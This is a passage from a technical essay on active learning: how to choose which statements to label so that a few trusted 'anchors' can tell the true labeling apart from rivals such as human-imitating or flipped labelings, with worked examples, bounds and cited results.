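T, H, P and L give the same labels to statements 1 to 8. Statement 9 is a true claim that the party denies, so P and L label it false. Statement 10 is a true claim that most people get wrong, so H and L label it false. Adding the flips T′, H′, P′ and L′ gives eight candidates.

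| Statement | T | H | P | L | T′ | H′ | P′ | L′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7 | true | true | true | true | false | false | false | false |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | false | false | false | false | true | true | true | true |
| 9 | true | true | false | false | false | false | true | true |
| 10 | true | false | true | false | false | true | false | true |

Every row contains four trues and four falses, so with equal weights, any first label halves the list. The same holds for every list that is *closed under flipping*, meaning that each candidate's flip is also on the list. Exactly one labeling in each pair marks a given example true, so q is 1/2 for every example in the pool, and the choice of example doesn't matter until the second label.

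Suppose the researcher labels statement 1 first. The answer is "true", which removes the four flips. T, H, P and L agree on statements 2 to 8, so q is 0 or 1 for each of these, and labeling one would remove none of the four. If the researcher chose the second statement at random from the remaining nine, the chance of wasting a label would be 7/9. Under the halving rule, the researcher chooses statement 9 or 10, because both have q = 1/2. Labeling 9 removes P and L, and labeling 10 then removes H.

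The researcher could also begin with statement 9. The answer "true" leaves T, H, P′ and L′, and labeling statement 10 then leaves T and L′. L′ remains because the loyalist is wrong about both disputed statements, so the reversed answers are right. T and L′ disagree about all of statements 1 to 8, so labeling any one of these shows which is correct. Labeling statements 9, 10 and any one of 1 to 8 is therefore enough, in any order. Fewer than three labels can't always be enough, because each provides at most one bit and distinguishing eight equally likely candidates takes three.

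A researcher has to label the easy statement too. If they labeled only statements 9 and 10, because those are controversial, they couldn't distinguish the correct labeling from one that gets every easy question wrong.

Nowak groups examples into cells so that each candidate gives the same label to every example in a cell. The ten statements here form four cells, one for each row of the table, so the researcher only has to calculate q once per cell. Under the halving rule, any example from the chosen cell works equally well, so the researcher can pick the one that the trusted source can answer most reliably.

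The first label does matter if a labeling and its flip have different weights, as they might with ICM. Suppose T, H, P and L each have a weight of 0.2 and each flip has 0.05. Statement 1 now has q = 0.8, so its label would provide 0.72 bits. Statement 9 has q = 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.5, so its label would provide a full bit, as would the label for statement 10. The halving rule now puts the two controversial statements first and the easy one last.

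### Query by committee

To apply the halving rule, the researcher needs the total weight of the labelings that call each example positive and of those that call it negative. These weights are easy to add up for a short list of labelings, but a version space can also contain infinitely many rules, such as all the settings of a probe's weights that fit the anchors. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposed estimating the split from a sample. The researcher draws an even number of rules at random from the version space and looks for an example that half of this committee calls positive and half calls negative. After getting its label, the researcher draws a new committee from the rules that remain. The method approaches exact halving as the committee size increases.

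Labelings saved from a Gibbs sampler can serve as a committee if the sampler has moved between the rival labelings many times. The fraction of saved labelings in which a statement is true then estimates q.

The committee can be very small. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, analyzed a version with two members:

1. Draw an unlabeled example at random.
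2. Draw two candidates at random, in proportion to their weights.
3. If they agree on the example, discard it and return to step 1.
4. If they disagree, get the label, remove the candidates that conflict with it, and return to step 1.

The procedure ends after a long run of examples without any disagreement.

The chance that the two members disagree on an example is 2q(1 − q), because one must label it "true" and the other "false". This is also the weight that the label would remove on average, since 1 − q² − (1 − q)² = 2q(1 − q). An evenly split example gets labeled half the time it comes up, and a 90–10 split 18% of the time. Drawing two members at random therefore favors informative examples without the need to calculate q.

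Seung and colleagues point out that the search for the next example takes longer as the remaining candidates become more alike, because the candidates disagree on fewer examples. They suggest that methods that construct their questions directly may do better here.

### Disagreement and shared uncertainty

Some candidates don't give every example a definite label, although we have assumed so far that they do. A CCS probe outputs a probability, and a rule added by hand may not label some examples at all. For example, "Label each statement by the speaker's party" gives no label to a statement about arithmetic.

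Rodler gives an example with five candidates in which the question that appears more uncertain is the worse choice. On one question, candidates with a total weight of 0.4 predict "true" and the others, with a total weight of 0.6, predict "false". A rival question is the same except that one of the candidates that predicted "false", with a weight of 0.2, makes no prediction. If half of its weight counts toward each answer, the rival appears balanced at 0.5 to 0.5, so someone who always labels the most uncertain example would prefer it. The rival is worse because the answer "false" removes the same candidates for both questions, but the answer "true" removes one candidate fewer for the rival.

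The problem is that uncertainty about the label can have two sources. The candidates may each be confident and disagree, in which case the label helps to choose between them. Or they may all be unsure, in which case it doesn't. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, separate the two with a measure called BALD, short for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement:

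information = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

Each prediction is the probability a candidate assigns to "true", and both averages use the candidates' weights. The first term is the total uncertainty about the label. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew which candidate was right, so subtracting it leaves the uncertainty that comes from disagreement between candidates. The table applies the formula to two equally weighted candidates.

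| Predictions | H(average) | Average H | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 bits |
| 1 and 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.31 bits |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |

We can check the third row by updating the weights after each possible answer. The average prediction is 0.75, so the answer "true" has probability 0.75. It raises the confident candidate's weight to 2/3 and lowers the unsure one's to 1/3, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty about which is right. The answer "false" has probability 0.25 and rules out the confident candidate, leaving no uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 0.75 × 0.92 = 0.69 bits, down from one bit, so the label provides 0.31 bits.

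When every candidate gives definite labels, the second term is zero and the formula reduces to H(q). In Rodler's example, if we count no answer as a prediction of 0.5, the original question provides 0.97 bits and the rival 0.80, so the formula correctly ranks the original question higher.

The last row of the table matters most for a real pool, where a vague statement, or one about next year's weather, may get 0.5 from every candidate. Anyone choosing by total uncertainty would label that statement first and learn nothing about the candidates. Houlsby and colleagues note that earlier methods based on total uncertainty did this in simple demonstrations, repeatedly choosing points with noisy labels or points near the boundary between the classes.

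The measure depends on the quality of the predictions, and Roger found that many CCS probes are overconfident. If two probes output 0.99 and 0.01 for a statement that neither can judge, the formula gives 0.92 bits, almost as much as for a clean disagreement.

### Disagreements that don't matter

Some real disagreements between labelings aren't worth settling. Suppose the list contains two slightly different versions of the truth and two of Alice's labeling, each with a weight of 1/4. Both versions of the truth label one text "true", and both versions of Alice's labeling label it "false". On another text, the two versions of the truth disagree with each other, and so do the two versions of Alice's labeling. Both texts have q = 1/2, and labeling either one provides one bit, but only labeling the first helps to choose between the truth and Alice's labeling.

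Instead of merging near-duplicates, the researcher can keep all the versions on the list and use a variant of BALD. Houlsby and colleagues divide what is unknown into a part of interest and a "nuisance" part. Here, the part of interest is which group the wanted labeling belongs to, and the nuisance part is which version it is within that group. The researcher averages the predictions within each group, then applies the formula to those averages. The text that separates the groups has averages of 1 and 0, so labeling it still provides one bit. The other text has an average of 0.5 in both groups, so labeling it provides no information about which group is right.

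Even when the candidates clearly differ, the halving rule can keep requesting labels for the wrong part of the problem. Freund and colleagues demonstrate this with two unknown thresholds between 0 and 1. The learner can ask whether a chosen number is at least as large as either threshold. At the start, all pairs of thresholds are equally likely, so the version space is a square with one side for each threshold. Asking about the midpoint of either side halves the area and provides exactly one bit of information.

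The halving rule allows the researcher to ask about the same threshold every time, which turns the square into a long, thin strip. Freund and colleagues consider someone who answers new questions by picking a random pair of thresholds from the version space. For questions about one threshold, the chance of error is a third of the remaining length of that threshold's side. If new questions are equally likely to concern either threshold, the overall error starts at 33%. Ten questions provide ten bits either way, but asking all ten about one threshold reduces the error only to 17%, while asking five about each reduces it to 1%.

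Their two-member committee avoids this problem because it draws its examples at random from the questions that actually occur. Once the strip is 32 times as long as it is wide, two random candidates are 32 times as likely to disagree on a question about the neglected threshold as on one about the other threshold, so nearly all further labels go to questions about the neglected threshold.

*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) makes the same criticism of BALD, which measures information about the candidates without considering which inputs the researcher wants predictions for. For a list of labelings, BALD scores a split over punctuation the same as a split over medical facts if both divide the weight in the same proportions. If two examples have similar values of q, it makes sense to label the one that separates candidates which also disagree about many of the questions the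 researcher needs answered.

### Choosing several examples at once

So far we have assumed that each answer arrives before the researcher chooses the next example. When the trusted source is a specialist who charges by the session, sending a batch of questions may be more practical. The obvious way to fill the batch is to score every example separately and take the highest-scoring ones.

This can fail badly because the most disputed examples may all be disputed in the same way. In the ten-statement example, every statement initially scores one bit. A batch of statements 1, 2 and 3 has a total score of three bits, but all three split the candidates into the same two groups, the original labelings and their flips. The answer to statement 1 determines the answers to the other two, so the batch provides only one bit. A batch of statements 1, 9 and 10 provides three. If the researcher broke ties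 at random, only 1 batch in 15 would contain both 9 and 10.

A larger pool makes this more likely. If half of 1,000 texts are about companies and the remaining candidates are the truth and Alice's labeling, 500 texts tie for the highest score and all split the two candidates in the same way. With reliable anchors, the researcher would learn no more from a batch of 20 of these texts than from one.

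Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, solve this by scoring the batch as a whole:

information from a batch = H(all the answers together) − sum over the examples of the average H(each prediction)

With definite labels, the second part is again zero, so we can sort the candidates into groups that give identical answers to the entire batch, add up the weight of each group, and take the entropy of these totals. Statements 1, 2 and 3 produce two groups of four candidates, for an entropy of one bit. Statements 1, 9 and 10 produce eight groups of one, for an entropy of three bits.

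Trying every possible batch would take far too long, so Kirsch and colleagues add one example at a time, each time choosing the one that raises the joint score the most. If the batch starts with statement 1, adding statement 3 leaves the score at one bit, while adding statement 9 raises it to two. Adding statement 10 next raises it to three.

Kirsch and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their neural networks classified each image many times with random parts switched off, so that the predictions acted as a committee. In one experiment, they added two slightly noisy copies of each image to the training set and chose images in batches of ten. Taking the ten highest individual scores did worse than choosing at random, because the batches filled up with copies. The joint score still worked well. On the original images, reaching 90% accuracy took a median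 of 90 labels with the joint score and 120 with individual scores.

The joint score doesn't remove every duplicate. *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) gives a case in which BatchBALD chooses the same point twice, and attributes this to BatchBALD's failure to separate uncertainty about the model from noise in the labels. This can happen if, for example, two equally weighted candidates predict 0.9 and 0.1. One label then provides 0.53 bits, and a second label for an identical example raises the total to 0.74. The extra 0.21 bits are real if the labels are noisy, because the second label is further evidence about which candidate is right. But the formula always counts them, because it assumes the labels are independent once we know the right candidate. "Cats are mammals" and "Every cat is a mammal" have the same correct label, so if the source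 is reliable, labeling the second adds nothing. Listing paraphrases as a single example before choosing the batch avoids this.

Even a perfectly chosen batch can need more labels than choosing one example at a time, because the researcher can't use earlier answers to choose later examples. Suppose there are four candidates, A, B, C and D, and three useful statements. The first separates A and B from C and D, the second is true only according to A, and the third is true only according to C. Someone choosing one at a time starts with the first statement, then needs the second if A and B remain or the third if C and D remain, so two labels are always enough. A batch has to include all three statements, since the researcher must send it before knowing which pair will remain.

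## How many anchors are needed

Picking one labeling out of 1,024 candidates can take as few as ten anchors or as many as 1,023. The number of candidates matters less than where in the pool they disagree. Both figures assume, as before, that the wanted labeling is among the candidates and that every anchor is correct.

### The fewest and the most

A true/false label provides at most one bit, so a plan needs at least log₂ M labels to be sure of distinguishing M candidates. A plan can identify some candidates with fewer labels only by using more for others, and if all the candidates are equally likely, the average is still at least log₂ M. Even the 20 bits that Roger thought were missing would take only 20 labels in the best case.

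At the other extreme, M − 1 labels are always enough, because labeling a disputed example removes at least one candidate whatever the answer. Some lists need nearly that many no matter which examples the researcher chooses. For example, a list of 101 candidates for a pool of 100 statements might contain the textbook labeling and 100 rivals, each differing from it on a single statement, a different one each time. If the textbook labeling is correct, every label removes exactly one rival, so the researcher has to label all 100 statements. If all 101 candidates are equally likely, the search takes 51 labels on average, compared with a floor of 6.7, since it stops as soon as an answer contradicts the textbook labeling.

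*Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* (Dasgupta, 2004) shows that this pattern arises in an ordinary setting. Suppose any number of points lie on a circle, and the candidates are all the ways of separating them with a straight line. A line can cut off any single point, so confirming that all the points have the same label requires labeling every one. A linear probe also divides the activations with a flat boundary, so a researcher who considered every possible probe, instead of a short list found by training, could have the same problem.

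The average number of labels needed over all the lines is much lower, because most lines cut off a long stretch of points. The researcher needs a few labels to hit the stretch and can then find each end by binary search. By Dasgupta's formula, 24 labels are enough to find a stretch of 250 points out of 1,000.

The textbook and its 100 rivals form a star, with one labeling in the middle and the others each one step away from it. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2015) defines the *star number* of a set of candidates as the size of the largest such star in the set. Hanneke and Yang found that when the labels contain little noise, the star number largely determines how many labels the best method needs in the worst case.

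Many of the labels needed in a star go to checking the answer. A researcher who guessed that the textbook was right would be correct without any labels, but would need 100 to be sure. Hanneke makes the general point that finding a good rule can take far fewer labels than verifying that it is good. The larger number is usually the relevant one for someone choosing between truth and imitation, because the label-free method already provided an unverified guess.

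### What the halving rule guarantees

Dasgupta proved a limit on how much the halving rule loses by looking only one label ahead. If the best possible plan needs Q* labels on average, the halving rule needs at most

4 · Q* · ln(1/π_min)

on average, where π_min is the smallest weight of any candidate. Both averages use the candidates' weights. With equal weights, π_min is 1/M, so the halving rule needs at most 4 ln M times as many labels as the best plan.

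The theorem requires correct labels, a list that contains the wanted labeling, and candidates that all differ somewhere in the pool. It bounds only the average number of labels, so the researcher may need many more if the rule finds the wanted labeling late.

Price and Zhou (2023), in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*, give a short argument for why the halving rule can't do too badly. Suppose some plan always finds the right candidate within *m* labels, and every answer agrees with the majority of the candidates. If at most a share *r* of the original list disagrees with the majority on any example in the pool, each label removes at most that share, so at least 1 − *mr* of the list is left at the end. But the plan leaves only one candidate, so *r* must be roughly 1/*m* or more. This means that some example splits off at least that share of the list, and the halving rule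 will select such an example.

The same reasoning applies to the remaining candidates, since a plan that works for the whole list also works for any part of it. Each label removes at least about 1/*m* of the remaining candidates, so after about *m* ln M labels only one is left. Dasgupta's theorem is harder to prove because a plan that needs few labels on average may still need very many for certain candidates, and the halving rule might be left with exactly those.

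The guarantee is loose when there are few candidate labelings. With eight candidates and a best plan that uses three labels, it allows up to 25 labels, although seven are always enough. With 1,024 candidates and a best plan that uses ten labels, it allows up to 277, well below the 1,023 that might be needed if the examples are labeled in a bad order.

*A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation* (Li, Liang and Mussmann, 2019) improved the factor for equal weights to 6 log₂ M / log₂ Q*. For 1,024 candidates, this is about 18 if the best plan averages ten labels and about 9 if it averages 100. The rule is therefore guaranteed to come closer to the best plan, in relative terms, when even that plan needs many labels.

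Dasgupta also constructed lists of candidates on which the halving rule uses more labels than necessary. The candidates might form several tight clusters, each easy to search once the researcher knows it is the right one. The examples that identify the right cluster may remove fewer candidates at first than other examples, so the rule does not choose them.

The halving rule can fall much further behind the best plan when the weights are very unequal. Dasgupta found a case with 201 candidates, weighted from 1/2 down to 1/2¹⁰¹, where the best plan needs fewer than three labels on average and the halving rule needs at least 50. Li and colleagues describe a precaution from earlier work, adjusting the weights before starting so that none is below 1/M². This seems sensible for coherent labelings anyway, because finding a labeling once in a million search runs is little evidence that its probability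 is one in a million.

### Why the best plan is hard to find

Li and colleagues credit Hyafil and Rivest with the proof that finding the best plan is NP-hard. A simpler task shows why this is hard. Suppose the researcher suspects which candidate is right and wants to confirm it with as few labels as possible. To rule out a rival, the researcher must label at least one example on which it differs from the suspected candidate. Each example would rule out a particular group of rivals, so the researcher wants the fewest examples that together rule out all of them. This is the *set cover* problem, for which even a good approximation is hard to compute.

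Price and Zhou used set cover to prove that it is NP-hard to guarantee a plan within a factor of *c* log M of the best, for some constant *c*. So no fast method can improve on the halving rule's general guarantee by more than a constant factor. A better guarantee might be possible when the weights are equal. Li and colleagues report that the largest factor known to be NP-hard to beat in that case is just under 4.

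These results concern long lists of candidate labelings. With 20 candidates, there are only about a million possible sets of remaining candidates, so a computer can find the best plan exactly by working out the best next example for each set, starting with the smallest. A researcher who has merged near-duplicates down to a dozen labelings therefore doesn't need an approximation.

### The disagreement coefficient

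The method by Cohn, Atlas and Ladner takes examples in random order and labels every one the candidates disagree on, however evenly they split. Huang, Salgia and Zhao (2019) point out in *Disagreement-based Active Learning in Online Settings* that skipping the examples they agree on is enough to cut the number of labels exponentially in a broad class of problems.

How many labels the method saves depends on how much of the pool the candidates disagree on as they get closer to the wanted labeling. Suppose each remaining candidate differs from the wanted labeling on at most 1% of the pool. If they all err on the same 1%, the method skips the other 99%. If each errs on a different 1%, together they may disagree on the whole pool, in which case the method skips nothing. Hanneke's *disagreement coefficient* is the share of the pool on which such candidates disagree, divided by the share on which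 each may be wrong. It is about 1 in the first case and 100 in the second.

In symbols, let V be a set of candidates. Its *region of disagreement* contains every example on which two members differ:

DIS(V) = {x : h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x) for some h₁ and h₂ in V}

Write f for the wanted labeling, B(f, r) for the candidates that differ from f on at most a share r of the pool, and P for the share of the pool that a region covers. The disagreement coefficient is

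θ(ε) = the largest value of P(DIS(B(f, r))) / r over all r > ε, or 1 if that is larger

where ε is the smallest difference the researcher cares about. (Strictly, it is the supremum, which the ratio may approach without reaching.)

In the ten-statement example, H and P each differ from T on one statement, a tenth of the pool. H, P and T disagree on statements 9 and 10, a fifth of the pool, so the ratio at r = 0.1 is 0.2/0.1 = 2. No other r gives a higher ratio, so the coefficient is 2. Each of the textbook's 100 rivals differs from it on 1% of the pool, and together their differences cover the whole pool, so the coefficient is 1/0.01 = 100. This equals the number of rivals in the star, and Hanneke and Yang proved that the coefficient's largest possible value always equals the star number.

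Once every remaining candidate is within r of the wanted labeling, the candidates disagree on at most a share θr of new examples, where θ is the coefficient. Halving r takes on the order of 1/r random examples, and the method labels at most a share θr of them, or about θ labels. Getting from r = 1 down to ε takes log₂(1/ε) halvings, so the total is roughly θ log₂(1/ε) labels. Hanneke proved a slightly larger bound, a constant times θ log²(1/ε), because it allows for unlucky draws. With ε = 1%, the rough formula gives 13 labels for a coefficient of 2 and more than 600 for a coefficient of 100, at which point the method is no better than labeling examples at random.

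Hanneke calculates the coefficient for simple rules about numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. If each candidate labels everything above some threshold true, candidates close to the right one differ from it only on numbers near its threshold, and θ = 2. If each candidate labels one interval true, θ is the larger of 4 and one divided by the right interval's length. An interval covering 5% of the range gives θ = 20, which reflects how many random examples must be labeled before one lands inside it. If the right interval contains only a single point, θ = 1/ε, the largest possible value, because a tiny interval could still be anywhere in the range.

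Hanneke also proved that this method can't generally avoid the dependence on θ, though other methods can. Price and Zhou give an example in which every statement is disputed but a few are far more useful than the rest. In a version with 1,024 candidates, ten statements give the binary digits of each candidate's number, and each of the other 1,024 statements is true according to only one candidate. The halving rule labels only the ten binary statements. A method that labels any disputed statement it comes across labels about 100, on average, before it reaches the first of the ten.

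Both methods need the pool to contain useful examples. Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, compares choosing examples from a pool with inventing them freely, when the candidates are flat boundaries through a fixed point. With an unlimited pool, the two approaches need nearly the same number of labels if no flat boundary contains a positive share of the examples and every direction, or its opposite, has some chance of appearing. If either condition fails, reaching error ε can take on the order of 1/ε labels from the pool but only log(1/ε) with invented examples.

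A limited pool can cause the same gap even when both conditions hold. Sharma shows that for any number of unlabeled examples, some distribution in three or more dimensions makes the informative ones too rare to appear among them. Collecting a larger pool requires no extra labels, but no pool of existing text will contain a statement on which truth and imitation differ if nobody has written one.

Most real lists also lack a perfect candidate. For such lists, Price and Zhou have a method that needs at most on the order of log M times as many labels as the best method, provided the researcher accepts an additional error of at least some constant multiple of the best candidate's error.

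Hanneke's newer theorem, in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, applies to any set of candidates and removes the disagreement coefficient from the largest term of the label count. That term equals the corresponding term for random labels multiplied by a factor proportional to the best candidate's error rate. If the best candidate is wrong on 8% of the pool, the term is much smaller than for random labels, even for a star. The smaller terms can still matter when the researcher has only a few dozen labels.

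### Random anchors

A researcher can draw anchors at random without a list of candidate labelings, and needs the list only to interpret them. If a rival labeling differs from the truth on a share *p* of the pool, each random anchor misses that share with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* anchors fail to rule out the rival with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Share of the pool on which the rival differs | Average number of random anchors to remove it | Random anchors until its chance of surviving is below 5% |
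|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5 |
| 10% | 10 | 29 |
| 5% | 20 | 59 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 |

One chosen anchor removes any one of these rivals, provided that the pool contains an example on which the rival differs from the truth. For small *p*, the last column is close to 3/*p*. A few random anchors are usually enough to remove the flip, which differs everywhere, or a rival like Banana/Shed, which differs on about half the pool. Many more are needed to remove a rival that agrees with the truth almost everywhere, as a good imitation of human judgment would on ordinary questions.

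The number of anchors needed grows fairly slowly with the number of rivals. If 20 rivals each differ on 1% of the pool, 597 random anchors are enough to bring the chance that any of them survives below 5%. A single such rival would require about half as many.

In the ten-statement example, the researcher needs labels for statements 9, 10 and one easy statement. Labeling in random order takes 7.4 labels on average to get all three. The later of statements 9 and 10 comes up in position 7.3 on average, and occasionally they come first and second, so the researcher still needs to label an easy statement. Skipping settled statements is enough to reduce the number to three, so the halving rule has no further advantage on such a small list.

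The gap is wider in a large pool. Suppose statements like 9 make up 1% of it, statements like 10 another 1%, and easy statements the remaining 98%. A random anchor has a 2% chance of being one of the two useful kinds, so on average it takes 50 draws to find the first useful anchor and another 100 to find one of the other kind. The researcher needs about 150 random anchors on average instead of three, and 366 to have a 95% chance of finding both kinds.

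### When a 1% difference matters

If the questions the researcher wants answered resemble the pool, and all mistakes are equally bad, choosing a rival that differs on 1% of the pool lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point. CCS got 29% of its questions wrong on average. When the best candidate makes that many mistakes, using 299 anchors to rule out the rival would make little sense, and the researcher could accept either labeling.

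Loosening the goal this way doesn't always reduce the number of labels needed. The textbook example needs no labels if one wrong label in 100 is acceptable, because the textbook labeling is then good enough whichever candidate is right. But Dasgupta notes that if up to *k* wrong labels are acceptable, a similar list whose rivals differ on larger groups of statements still takes on the order of *m*/*k* labels, where *m* is the size of the pool. A pool of 1,000 statements could still need about 100 labels even if ten wrong ones are allowed.

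A disagreement over 1% of the pool matters when such questions make up much more than 1% of the labeling's eventual use. People are more likely to consult a model where experts are unsure or most people are wrong than on whether cats are mammals, and those are the questions on which a labeling that imitates people differs from the true one. If such questions make up 40% of the eventual use, a rival that is 99% accurate on the pool is wrong on 40% of the questions it is used for. The mistakes may also be more harmful, as when the disputed 1% of a medical pool concerns dangerous drug combinations. And if another model learns from the labels by trial and error, its training can favor the kinds of answers that are wrongly rewarded.

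The researcher therefore needs far fewer random anchors when drawing them from the intended questions. A rival labeling that differs on 40% of those questions has less than a 5% chance of matching all six anchors drawn from them, while getting below 5% with anchors from the original pool takes 299. Drawing from the intended questions requires a trusted source that can answer them, and finding one is often the hard part.

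### Anchors for combining weak supervisors

So far, the researcher has had to choose one of several alternative labelings. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) study a related problem in which the researcher combines labels from several imperfect sources. These *weak supervisors* might be small models, simple rules or language models acting as judges. A *student* model learns from a weighted average of their labels, and the researcher has to choose the weights. Li and Cai ask how much of this choice can be made using unlabeled data, and how many correct labels, which they also call anchors, are needed for the rest.

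They show with a small example that unlabeled data may not be enough to identify the correct answer. Each input has three features, u, z and v, each randomly +1 or −1. One supervisor answers 2u + z + v and the other −2u + z − v. In one possible world the correct answer is ½u + v. In another it is −½u − v, which is the same answer with its sign reversed, like a labeling and its flip. The inputs and the supervisors' answers are the same in both worlds, so no amount of unlabeled data can show which world is real.

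The student can use only u and z, so it learns 2u + z from the first supervisor and −2u + z from the second. If the first supervisor has weight *w* and the second has weight 1 − *w*, the student learns 2(2*w* − 1)u + z. In the first world, the best coefficient for u is ½, so the best weights are 5/8 and 3/8. In the second world, it is −½, so the best weights are 3/8 and 5/8.

Equal weights make the coefficient zero, which adds (½)² = ¼ to the squared error of the best weights in either world. Li and Cai prove that no method without anchors can guarantee a smaller expected loss in both worlds. A single exact anchor would be enough to tell the two worlds apart, because the correct answer is never zero and has opposite signs in them.

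In the general problem the anchors are noisy, and the number needed depends on what the unlabeled data leaves unresolved. With *k* supervisors, the students that the researcher could train differ along at most *k* − 1 directions. Some of these may already be settled if the researcher knows exactly how the supervisors learned from the truth. Let *d* be the number of directions that remain unresolved, counting a partly settled direction as a fraction. With *n* random anchors whose noise has variance σ², the expected extra error from choosing imperfect weights is on the order of σ²*d*/*n*. The size of the student's representation doesn't enter the formula.

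Simulations agreed closely with this. The extra error times *n*/σ² should be about *d*, and Li and Cai measured 2.16, 4.27 and 8.65 for *d* = 2, 4 and 8. Doubling the number of unresolved directions therefore doubles the number of anchors needed for the same extra error.

Another simulation shows that duplicate decisions require almost no extra anchors. Each decision was whether a student would do better than the labels it learned from, which came from one supervisor or a mixture of several. When all the decisions depended on the same missing information, about 100 to 110 anchors were enough to get every decision right 90% of the time, whether there were 2 decisions or 256. When they depended on unrelated information, the number of anchors needed rose from 175 for 2 decisions to 749 for 256.

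Li and Cai also have a formula for rare cases. They divide the inputs into cells, where cell ℓ has probability p_ℓ and the correct answer in it can be as large as B_ℓ. If the anchors are random and free of noise, the smallest extra error that any method can guarantee is

Σ p_ℓ · B_ℓ² · (1 − p_ℓ)ⁿ

Each term is the product of the cell's probability, how bad a mistake there is (B²), and the probability that none of the *n* anchors landed in the cell. With 100 anchors, a cell with probability 1% and B² = 1 contributes 0.004. If a mistake there is 100 times as bad (B² = 100), the same cell contributes 0.37. Rare cells therefore add little to the total when mistakes in them are no worse than elsewhere, but they can dominate it when mistakes in rarer cells are worse.

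These results apply to numerical answers scored by squared error and to students that learn linearly from their labels, such as a linear probe on fixed activations. The theory covers full fine-tuning of a language model only if a linear approximation describes it well. All the experiments use synthetic data, and Li and Cai don't establish how often real supervisors behave like their examples. They analyze only randomly selected anchors. In the noise-free formula, one deliberately chosen anchor in a rare cell would remove that cell's entire contribution, but they don't work out how many anchors this approach would save when the labels are noisy.

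## What an answer does to the candidates

So far, a candidate labeling has stayed on the list only if it matched every anchor. This rule works when the trusted source never makes mistakes and one candidate is completely right. When either condition fails, the researcher can reweight the candidates after each answer instead of removing any, or use the answers to search for labelings that aren't on the list yet.

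### Removing candidates

If the source answers wrongly with probability *e*, independently each time, the right labeling is still a candidate after *n* answers with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With a 5% error rate, that probability is about 60% after ten answers, the fewest that can single out one of 1,024 candidates.

The researcher may get no warning that the correct candidate is gone. In the ten-statement example, each of the eight possible combinations of labels for statements 1, 9 and 10 matches exactly one of the eight candidates. If the source wrongly labels statement 9 "false" and gets the other two right, only P remains, the labeling of the well-informed party spokesperson. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2010) calls eliminating candidates this way brittle because one mishap can exclude the best candidate forever.

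The halving rule adds to the problem because it favors questions whose answers the researcher can't predict from earlier ones, so a wrong answer rarely contradicts anything. Catching mistakes takes some redundancy. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, consider a source that gives exactly one wrong answer, on an unknown example. If every two candidates differ on at least three examples, labeling the whole pool still identifies the right candidate, because it conflicts with only one answer and every other candidate conflicts with at least two. T and H, the truth and the typical human's labeling, differ only on statement 10, so if that is the one wrong label, H fits every answer.

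### Reweighting candidates

A gentler method uses Bayes' rule. If *e* is the probability that an answer is wrong, it multiplies a candidate's weight by 1 − *e* if the candidate agrees with the answer and by *e* if it doesn't, then rescales the weights to add up to one. When two candidates disagree about an example, the answer changes the odds between them by a factor of (1 − *e*)/*e*, which is 4 when *e* is 0.2. A lead of four answers therefore multiplies the odds by 4⁴ = 256, whether the score is 4–0 or 12–8.

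The table starts from even odds and assumes that the researcher keeps labeling different examples that the two candidates dispute.

| Error rate | Change in odds per answer | Lead needed for at least 100 to 1 | Average number of answers to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 9 | 3 | 3.7 |
| 20% | 4 | 4 | 6.6 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 6 | 15 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 12 | 59 |

The halving rule works as before, with *q* calculated from the updated weights. Nowak compares reweighting with asking each question several times, taking the majority answer and removing the candidates that disagree with it. For 1,024 thresholds on a line and a 20% error rate, Nowak's results guarantee a 95% chance of success after about 590 answers with repeated questions, and after about 200 with a slightly randomized form of reweighting. Both figures are cautious. Asking each of the ten questions 15 times, for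 150 answers in total, would be enough.

The researcher has to assume some error rate, and Nowak's guarantee requires the assumed rate to be higher than the real one. Guessing too high only slows the search. However, a researcher who assumes 5% when the real rate is 20% will treat a lead of two answers as odds of 361 to 1, when the odds are only 16 to 1.

### Sources that repeat their mistakes

These calculations assume that each answer is right or wrong independently of the others. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) calls noise *persistent* if repeating a question always brings the same answer. Measurement errors may average out over repeated readings, but a doctor who believes a myth about a drug will probably repeat it every time. Four identical answers from that doctor to one question are worth 4 to 1, the same as a single answer. *Optimal Decision Tree and Adaptive Submodular Ranking with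 Noisy Outcomes* (2023) also says that repeating a test removes independent noise but not persistent noise.

The remedy is to label other examples that the same candidates label differently, if the pool has any. This helps only if the source's mistakes on different examples are unrelated, and not if they all fit the same wrong candidate.

Golovin, Krause and Ray handle persistent errors by replacing each candidate with a group of "noisy copies", one for each pattern of mistakes the source might make. The source's answers always match some copy exactly. The researcher only needs to find out which group that copy belongs to, and here the halving rule can waste many questions.

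Suppose there are 100 equally likely copies, 99 in one group and one in a group of its own. There are also 100 questions, and the answer to each is "true" under a different copy and "false" under the other 99. Asking the question that is "true" under the lone copy shows immediately which group is correct. But every question splits the copies 99 to 1, so the halving rule can't distinguish that question from the others and may need about 50 questions on average.

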